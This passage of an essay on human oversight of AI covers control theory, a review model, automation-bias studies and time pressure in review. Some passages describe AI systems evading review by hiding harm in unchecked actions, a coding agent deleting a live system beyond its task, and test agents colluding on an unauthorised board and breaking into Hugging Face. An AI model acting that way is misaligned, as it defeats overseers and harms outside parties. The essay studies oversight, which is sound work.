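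People can control a system without operating it when it acts. A drunk driver who was in no state to avoid a crash is still responsible for it because of her earlier decision to drink. Similarly, a commander could in principle keep control of a weapon that selects its own targets by using it only where he knows it will behave as he intends. When they wrote, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that commanders understood such weapons well enough to do this. People can also change the surroundings instead of the machine, for example by giving self-driving cars separate lanes if the cars cannot cope with cyclists.

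Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply these ideas to AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own. They rely on a distinction between immediate reasons, such as the reason to brake now, and the broader plans and values behind them. A self-driving car can brake, merge and give way perfectly without following its passenger's preference for a safe trip over a fast one. If an agent handles dozens of emails an hour, requiring its owner to approve each action would defeat the purpose of using it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues therefore want the owner, before the agent starts, to set rules, values and conditions for when it should consult her. She would then inspect its records and revise the rules.

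### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that much of the writing on loss of control never defines control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, even though it happens reliably, because it would happen whatever goals anyone set.

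Control in this sense requires four things. Someone must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. There must be a working control loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, intervening, and sensing the result. The system must have enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it, which the cybernetician Ross Ashby called "requisite variety". And the goals of its parts must not conflict with the goals of the whole.

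A standard example is a heating system that keeps a room at a steady temperature. It fails in a blizzard if the heater is too weak, and in ordinary weather if the thermostat takes a reading only once a year. It also fails if the heater is strong enough but someone has set it never to run at full power. Similarly, a company that can easily answer one freedom-of-information request may miss every legal deadline when a thousand arrive together. A correct intervention can also come too late, as when a doctor prescribes the right antibiotic but the infection spreads before the medicine arrives.

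Chin and colleagues give an example close to the engineer's situation. A person oversees an assembly process that is so complex she cannot work out what to do, so she does nothing and the process continues without her. They call this a predictable failure because it follows from the way the job was designed rather than from a mistake in doing it.

### Must people control the AI itself?

On all three accounts, control requires a working connection between what is happening, what some person or organisation understands about it, and what happens next. Being present and having formal authority is not enough. The accounts differ on whose purposes count.

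For Sterz and colleagues, the racist admissions overseer is ineffective because his intentions do not fit his role. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system can serve bad ends while under meaningful human control, as when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack. On Chin and colleagues' account, whether there is control depends on whose control is meant. The overseer controls what he wants to control, but the university has lost control of its admissions. Either the overseer's control or the university's could satisfy a treaty that demands "human control" without saying which humans must control what.

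They also disagree about control of the AI itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the most of the machine, since its own behaviour has to respond to human reasons. For Sterz and colleagues, power over a system's effects can be enough. Chin and colleagues say their account does not require people to control AI systems. They focus on whether people can still get the things they care about. People can lose that ability without any AI gaining control, for instance if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts.

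Suppose a city uses software to decide who gets help with rent. If nobody at the city can alter the software, but a well-staffed appeals office corrects every wrong refusal before the tenant loses her home, then by Chin and colleagues' definition the city still controls whether tenants get help. If the city can switch the software off in a second, but nobody notices that it is refusing every pensioner, the city has lost that control.

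This is a good reason to look beyond the machine, but it is less reassuring where the danger is greatest. The appeals office works because the software makes a limited kind of mistake, slowly enough for caseworkers to correct. Chin and colleagues themselves require that people have enough capacity to counter whatever the system does. A system that keeps improving itself may eventually exceed any fixed capacity, and restraining it could then be the only practical way for people to keep control of anything else.

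### A simple model of review

None of these accounts says how much harm a given arrangement would prevent. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, come closer, since they judge oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Where the overseer's job is to catch errors, they say, success depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and how well the available interventions work. Adding the number of actions that anybody looks at gives a rough formula:

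share of harmful actions stopped = r × d × k

Here r is the fraction of harmful actions that a person reviews, d is the chance that the reviewer detects the harm in a reviewed action, and k is the chance that her intervention then comes in time. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

In a hypothetical office, one person reviews every action, so r is 1, and no action takes effect without her signature, so k is also 1. But she sees only a bare summary of each action and recognises one harmful action in ten. She therefore stops 1 × 0.1 × 1, or 10%, of the harm.

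Another office carefully reviews a random 30% of actions, so d is 0.8. Reviewers sometimes finish after the action has taken effect, which lowers k to 0.9. This office stops 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 21.6%. It prevents more than twice as much harm as the office with universal sign-off, even though no human sees 70% of what the system does and an inspector who counted signatures would prefer the other office.

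| Illustrative arrangement | r | d | k | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on every action | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
| Careful review of a random 30% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 21.6% |
| Careful review of a 30% chosen by a good screening tool | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8% |
| Careful review of every action, before it takes effect | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 80% |

Random sampling cannot stop a larger share of errors than the share of decisions it covers. With the same staff, it is better only if the extra time per case improves detection enough. In this example, d has to rise from 0.1 to above 0.37. A lone rent clerk who spent twenty minutes on each case would review only 4% of the decisions, so even a perfect clerk would miss nearly all the errors.

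Choosing what to review helps more. Sterz and colleagues mention tools that pick out the outputs a person should look at. If such a tool puts 90% of the harmful actions into the 30% that people review, r rises to 0.9 and the office stops 64.8% of the harm, but somebody then has to oversee the tool.

In the model's terms, the Beijing ban on unapproved copying and improvement sets r and k to 1, at least on paper, but does not raise d. If the approver never reads the request, d is zero, which makes the product zero.

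### When harm is rare

The formula counts the harms that reviewers catch but ignores the harmless actions they object to. A reviewer who objected to everything would catch every harm and be of no use. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory, which accounts for both by separating an overseer's sensitivity (how well she can tell bad outputs from good ones) from her response bias (how readily she objects).

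Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and an overseer reviews every action. She detects 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly objects to 5% of the rest, which would be respectable accuracy in many jobs.

- True alarms: 80% of 10, which is 8.
- False alarms: 5% of 9,990, which is about 500.

Only about one alarm in 63 is real. If the overseer spends ten minutes investigating each, she needs about 85 hours to find eight harmful actions, and she still misses two others. If she reverses everything she suspects, she reverses about 500 good decisions to prevent eight bad ones. This is one way human oversight can introduce errors, a danger that Gaube and colleagues also raise.

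Nearly all her suspicions turn out to be wrong, more because harm is rare than because she lacks skill. For half of her alarms to be real, she would have to cut her false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.08%. She could do that by objecting less readily, but then she would miss more harm. Being wrong so often also gives her an understandable reason to stop acting on her suspicions, apart from the automation bias that experiments have found.

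A second reviewer can reduce false alarms. Suppose the office acts only when two reviewers, each as accurate as the overseer above, independently object. Together they catch 64% of the harmful actions, or about six, and raise about 25 false alarms instead of 500. One alarm in five is now real, but about four harmful actions get through instead of two.

### Where the model breaks down

That calculation assumes that the two reviewers make different mistakes. If both read the same AI-written summary, which leaves out the pension figure, both will miss the error and the second reviewer will add no protection. Errors also repeat within one person's work. Software that mixes up yearly and monthly pensions will do so for every applicant with a similar form, and a clerk who doesn't know the rule will miss every case. An average of 21.6% may combine kinds of harm that reviewers nearly always stop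 with kinds they never stop.

Repetition can also help the overseer. Suppose ten harmful actions come from one fault, and a sampling office has a 24% chance of noticing each (0.3 × 0.8). If those chances are independent, the office has about a 94% chance of noticing at least one. Somebody can then repair the software and protect everyone who comes later. A small sample can therefore be worth much more than the formula implies, if the office treats an error as evidence about the system instead of just correcting the one case.

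The formula treats r, d and k as fixed, but a system that adapts to its reviewer could lower r and d. If it can tell which actions people will review, it could confine its harmful ones to the rest. The office would still review 30% of actions, but r, the fraction of harmful actions reviewed, would fall to zero. A system trained to win approval may also learn to make bad work look good, which lowers d without anyone intending it. Tests of real overseers with planted errors would overestimate d if those errors were easier to see than the system's own.

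The formula also gives every harmful action the same weight. If an agent tried to send nine rude letters and empty one bank account, an overseer who stopped only the letters would score 90%.

Sometimes actions that are harmless individually add up to harm. Baum and colleagues discuss an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group, answering routine messages and declining low-priority requests. Each refusal might be reasonable, but if the agent has turned away nearly every student who asked for advice over a year, it has done real harm. A reviewer who checked the messages one by one would have found nothing to stop, and by the time the pattern is clear in the records, the harm is done. Rules set in advance could help if the head of the group had thought to tell the agent that students matter. The engineer's monthly approvals may also add up to a loss of control, even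 though no single approval gives control away.

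## Automation bias: why overseers accept what the system says

An overseer who has the authority to refuse, the full case file and plenty of time may still approve a bad proposal because the system that produced it is nearly always right. This is automation bias, which also includes missing a problem because the system did not report it. Researchers have studied it for decades, and their results vary widely on how strong it is and what reduces it.

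### How reliability reduces checking

Suppose the rent software gets 20 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, and a clerk with access to the files spots 80% of the errors in the cases he checks. In his first month he checks every case and finds 16 errors per 1,000 decisions. That seems few, so he starts checking one case in four and finds four errors per 1,000 decisions. If he judges the software by the errors he finds, it now looks four times as reliable, which seems a good reason to check even less. When he checks one case in twenty, he finds fewer than one error per 1,000 decisions, although the software still gets 20 wrong.

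He could avoid this mistake by dividing the errors he finds by the cases he checks, since four in 250 is the same rate as 16 in 1,000. But he would have to record which cases he skipped, and few offices ask for that.

Users of AI describe parts of this loop. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users. One checked the system's work at first and then relaxed: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started checking again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

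The same researchers then had 36 programmers supervise a coding agent through six tasks, some with hidden defects. When a hidden defect came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, the programmers caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in only 1 of 11. This suggests that vigilance fades quickly, but the samples are small. Overall, programmers caught about 40% of hidden defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

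A much larger experiment found no sign that first impressions matter. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The first three were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest, and this made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven. Ten figures may be too few for trust to build up or collapse. Bengio and colleagues reviewed the wider research and conclude that early experience of a system strongly shapes later behaviour, so the evidence on first impressions is mixed.

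Rare errors are also harder to spot, whatever the overseer thinks of the system. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Dr. Wolfe, a Harvard professor of radiology, as saying that people who read breast scans miss a larger share of cancers as cancer becomes rarer. About 0.4% of women screened have the disease. If the same is true of software errors, improving a system makes its remaining errors harder for people to catch.

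The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested people on a simulated flight task and found that those with a reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored their instruments worse than those without one. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and explained over-reliance as a problem of attention. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have many other things to think about.

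### Bad advice and missing warnings

Skitka and her colleagues distinguished two kinds of error. An overseer makes an error of commission when she follows bad advice despite evidence against it, as the clerk would if he approved the decision to refuse the pensioner even though he had the correct pension figure in front of him. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as the clerk would if he overlooked a forged payslip because the software usually flags forgeries and had not flagged this one.

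Radiologists make both kinds of error. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested errors of commission. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the scale radiologists use to grade findings. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of errors of omission. Ten experienced readers from Britain's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the system missed.

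| Readers | What the AI got wrong | Success in the comparison | Success when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Suggested the wrong category | 79.7%, with correct suggestions | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Suggested the wrong category | 81.3%, with correct suggestions | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Suggested the wrong category | 82.3%, with correct suggestions | 45.5% |
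| Screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience (Taib and colleagues) | Failed to mark a cancer | 71%, without AI | 39% |

Experience helps, but even the most experienced radiologists did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. A later simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), also found that more advanced trainees were much less susceptible, though the size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only 20 trainees.

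The drops in the first three rows probably exaggerate the harm. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, so the gap includes whatever help the correct suggestions gave. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the results do not generalise directly to clinical practice. A real product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40 would probably soon lose its users' trust.

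The missed cancers are more worrying for oversight, because the readers had no bad advice to reject. Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) attributes them to reduced search effort when the AI failed to highlight the right area. Eye-tracking showed that the readers looked around the image slightly less in these cases, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. False alarms did not cause similar harm. When the AI marked something harmless, the readers correctly dismissed 39% of cases, compared with 21% when they read alone.

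The AI may not account for the whole drop, because every reader did the unaided round first. If readers had become less willing to recall patients by the second round, they would also have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms.

The researchers suggest that manufacturers should put more effort into avoiding missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. But extra marks slow readers down. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a median reading time of 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

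### When reliance is reasonable

Following a system that is usually right is often sensible. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which most doctors would consider a good trade.

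Reliance on an AI's advice becomes a bias when a person disregards evidence against the advice, or doesn't look at evidence that she could easily have checked. Poorer results when the AI is wrong are not enough to show bias, because anyone who gives weight to good advice will sometimes make mistakes by following it.

A doctor who wants an answer from the system cares about her average accuracy, but an overseer is valuable almost entirely in the cases where the system is wrong. An overseer may therefore rely on the system in a way that would be reasonable for a user and still be no use as a safeguard.

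Chanda and colleagues report 48 decisions in which a physician had the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%). Physicians kept it in only 8 of the 23 decisions where they thought at least one of the AI's sources supported its wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they thought none did. Apparent support also made physicians more willing to accept correct advice, so removing the sources would do harm too. These groups are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so those already inclined to believe the AI may have been more likely to see support.

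Results from lung pathology look more reassuring. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists erred by adopting a wrong AI prediction in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so it misled them in about 10% of the cases where it could have. The 0.2% is useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the system, but the 10% better measures how well pathologists oversee it, and it is still much better than the radiologists' result.

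### Programmers and hidden defects

Of these groups, the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment do the work most like that of the engineer who approves new AI systems. In each task the agent wrote Python code, which the programmer could read, test, edit or ask about. The programmer also ran automatic checks and could not finish until the code passed them. In two of the six tasks the agent's code passed the checks but was wrong, for instance because it failed in an unusual case.

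The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality. Even so, the programmers missed 43 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

Beginners caught 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience of using AI agents had no detectable effect. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on repairs. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing in the successful tasks, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so keyboard activity could be a misleading measure of diligence.

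The experiment can't show how many of the misses were due to automation bias. No group reviewed the same code without the reassurance of a passed check, and some defects were much harder than others, with a success rate of 8% on one task and 75% on another.

### Overseers who resist good advice

People also reject advice that they should accept. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third decided alone, another third had recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had recommendations from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers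 told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the biased AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. A coin toss would agree with the AI half the time, so the professionals were mostly relying on their own judgment. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to rely on a machine, rather than automation bias.

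Even so, the biased AI changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, while those with the biased AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender preference but not the preference by nationality. Professionals who ignored many of the biased AI's recommendations still discriminated in the same direction as it did. Ignoring those recommendations did not protect against the bias, because professionals ignored the fair AI's recommendations just as much.

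Other experiments have found more straightforward deference. In a University of Washington experiment described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people choosing job candidates reproduced the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations.

Under-reliance also occurs in medicine. In a randomised trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians with a wrong answer kept it in 61 of the 171 cases where the AI had the right one. Overconfidence may explain some of this. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to discount good recommendations.

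Programmers also adopt suggestions from AI code reviewers less often than suggestions from human ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that they adopted 16.6% of the AI suggestions. Programmers may be right to adopt fewer of them, since the AI suggestions they adopted tended to add more complexity to the code.

This makes it harder to design a remedy, because general suspicion also has a drawback. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants with a lower opinion of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but they also changed more figures that were already correct.

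### What the remedies achieve

Training seems the obvious remedy for automation bias. The 2025 randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* enrolled 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

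The doctors offered faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole loss fell on the three cases with faulty advice, accuracy on those cases dropped by about 28 points. The doctors could choose whether to look at the advice, and around 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Every participant had taken the 20-hour training course, so the trial doesn't show whether the course helped, only that a large effect remained after it.

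Warnings have had similar results. The recruiters and bankers knew that their AI was biased, and the programmers knew that their checks were incomplete. Neither experiment had an unwarned group for comparison, so the warnings may have helped somewhat, but they did not make people reliable overseers.

Explanations help overseers when they make an AI's answers easier to check. Otherwise they can just make the answers more persuasive. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper also mentions explanations that improved people's judgement by making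 clear where the model's reasoning differed from theirs.

Displaying the AI's confidence worked better in *Engaging with AI* (2025). It helped people rely on the system when it was right and resist it when it was wrong, while textual explanations and human feedback had little effect. The method depends on the system having low confidence in its wrong answers. If its confidence in a wrong answer is high, the display could make people more likely to accept the error.

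Another approach is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a measure that interrupts quick acceptance. Forcing functions have reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations in some experiments, but the most effective ones also tend to frustrate users, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three such interventions did not reduce bias in judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians always answered first but still switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 17 of 48 cases.

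Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but it had no consistent effect. They also required some participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and those participants rejected fewer figures. Sterz and colleagues had raised this concern about overseers who must file a report to override a system. But the extra work also discouraged mistaken objections, so overall accuracy did not fall. Knowledge mattered far more than the bonus or the extra work. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules.

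Feedback looks more promising. Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they caught rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone got the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The programmers' confidence barely changed, so the feedback doesn't seem to have taught them when to doubt themselves.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, reports that interventions of this sort have a mixed record, and that several had neutral or negative effects on appropriate reliance. Bengio and colleagues mention another proposal, "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its employees depend too much on AI. Drills would at least measure overreliance in the setting where employees use the system.

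### What an approval clause assumes

A red line that allows an act if a human approves it depends on people refusing more often when the act is dangerous. Suppose two engineers each review 1,000 proposals, ten of them dangerous. Both refuse 2% of the safe proposals. The first refuses 80% of the dangerous ones, and the second, who has come to trust the system, refuses 4%.

Both engineers comply with the Beijing clause on copying and improvement, but the first lets two dangerous proposals through and the second lets through nine or ten. The first refuses about 28 proposals in all (2.8%) and the second about 20 (2.0%). An inspector who compared their records might attribute the difference in refusal rates to temperament.

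The recruiters and bankers resemble the second engineer in that they refused often, but no more often when the AI was biased. Meeting a minimum refusal rate would therefore be very weak evidence of meaningful oversight.

A ban on deception doesn't solve this problem either, because automation bias also occurs with honest systems. The mammography software concealed nothing when it missed a cancer. If AI systems respect every red line for several years, their overseers will have good reason to stop checking them closely.

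It is uncertain how far these experiments apply to approving steps in AI development. Unlike the participants, the engineer may have colleagues who review the same proposal, and she can run tests or demand more evidence before she signs. She also makes one large decision a month, which is less likely to dull her attention than a stream of small ones. Deference in experiments may not carry over to ordinary work either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign in doctors' notes that the doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments.

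Other differences make her position worse. The experiments contained far more errors than she is likely to see, including three faulty recommendations out of six in the Pakistani trial, and people tend to miss rare problems. The advice in the two doctors' studies came from ChatGPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, and newer models probably make fewer obvious mistakes. She may never find out which of her past approvals were wrong, and so miss the feedback that seems to have helped the programmers. She also has thousands of pages of code and test results to approve, and people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

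The participants in most of these studies could also do the task themselves. The dermatologists got 71% of the questions right before they saw any advice, and the screening readers found 71% of the cancers that the AI would later miss. The engineer cannot understand parts of her proposal without help from other AI systems, so she could write very little if her company asked her to record her own verdict before she saw the AI systems' verdicts.

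## Too little time and too little expertise

An overseer who resists automation bias can still fail because she has too little time for her decisions or does not understand them. Effort helps only a little in either case. However conscientious the rent clerk is, 48 seconds per decision leaves no time to read a file.

### The arithmetic of review

If a company runs 1,000 AI agents and each takes 20 consequential actions an hour, people would have 20,000 actions to check every hour. These might include paying a supplier or changing a program that other people rely on. If each check takes two minutes, checking an hour's actions would take 40,000 minutes, enough to occupy about 670 people working without breaks. Covering nights and weekends too would take about 2,800 people working 40-hour weeks.

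A slightly understaffed team quickly falls behind. If 20,000 actions need checking each hour and a team of 600 can check 18,000, the backlog grows by 2,000 an hour. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 16,000 actions are waiting, and a new one waits about 53 minutes to be checked. The agents must either pause until their actions are checked or proceed without the check.

Waiting for review slows agents down even if a reviewer is always free. An agent that pauses for two minutes after each of its 20 actions needs 100 minutes to do an hour's work. The company would need only 400 reviewers at a time because its agents would act less often. But it would also lose 40% of their output, while a competitor that let its agents continue without waiting would lose none.

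Two minutes may not be enough anyway. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how outsiders might detect loss of control, partly by interviewing 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI. They found that once agents prove useful, the people overseeing them lose track of what the agents have already done. A reviewer needs that history because an action may look alarming only to someone who remembers the ones before it.

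The company could have people review only the actions that are hard to undo. If that is one action in a hundred, 67 reviewers could spend twenty minutes on each. But someone or something must pick out the right 200 actions every hour, and an agent's assigned task is a poor guide to which ones they are. Bollinger and colleagues report that in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, assigned a routine bug fix, deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A company that chose what to review by the importance of the task would probably not have reviewed that deletion.

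### Approval in seconds

The other way to save time is to still require a sign-off on everything but spend less time on each one. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, described an extreme case. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and so as possible targets for air strikes. Early in the war, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone. One officer reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male.

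That check could catch only a mistake about the target's sex. It could not distinguish militants from men with a loose connection to them or none at all, and the officers said the system sometimes marked such people. They knew the system made errors in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and the check would have caught almost none of the men among them.

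The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of their own practice. Later articles repeat it, including one by Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a project at Utrecht University, but they rely on the same interviews, so they do not confirm it. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* points out that the Guardian's separate report also used the same sources. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the army opens its systems to them.

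The IDF denies using any AI system that identifies militants. It told the Guardian that the system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom the army may attack. Under IDF directives, analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal definitions. In its reply, the IDF did not say how long an examination takes. According to an interview with Abraham in the AI Incident Database, the army had acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace" in an earlier statement.

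The directive and the officer's account could both be accurate. An army can require an independent examination while its commanders press for speed, and a hurried officer may spend 20 seconds on it. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports that the Guardian's sources described such pressure. Before the war, several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed off. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets. One officer claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

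If the officers are right, the army was short of time partly by choice. At an hour per target, 100 analysts working eight-hour days could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about nine weeks. Abraham cites a 2021 book by the officer who was commanding the intelligence unit 8200 when the article appeared, which describes a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets and proposes a machine to resolve it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes two critics, Renic and Schwarz, who think the purpose of such systems is "target expansion, not refinement". An organisation that adopts a system to speed up human review is unlikely to give its reviewers an hour per target.

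A case in American health insurance is better documented. In 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal company documents, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the company rejects it for medical reasons. At Cigna, software called PXDX compared each diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepted for it. Former employees said that doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took only 10 seconds.

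PXDX is a matching list more than ten years old, so this kind of oversight does not require advanced AI. At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 reviews add up to 100 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of nearly 80 doctors over those two months.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its officials expected the change to produce about 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the ordinary way can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna added the test, although it would have lost money on the change if its doctors had read the files.

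Appeals could correct the mistakes, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna denied his claim for a $350 blood test. The test had found the vitamin D deficiency that his doctor suspected. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

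Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings and that the description of doctors rejecting claims unexamined was "incorrect". It also said that the reviews do not deny care because they happen after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. The Hospitalist reported that two members later sued in California, alleging that Cigna fails to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

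At speeds like these, the company with 1,000 agents could put a human approval on every action quite cheaply.

| Time per action | Reviewers needed at any moment for 20,000 actions an hour |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes, as for the rent clerk with access to the file | 6,667 |
| 2 minutes | 667 |
| 48 seconds, as for the rent clerk without access | 267 |
| 20 seconds, as the Israeli officer described | 111 |
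| 1.2 seconds, the average in Cigna's documents | 7 |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI's staff set the tasks, decided what the agents could reach, received security alerts and could stop the test, but they did not try to approve every action. They intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

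Afterwards, three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The timeline below follows OpenAI's technical report and its shorter public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

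| 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what this meant |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity knocked out a shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses it had found |
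| 7 July | Nothing new | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
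| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved | It told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

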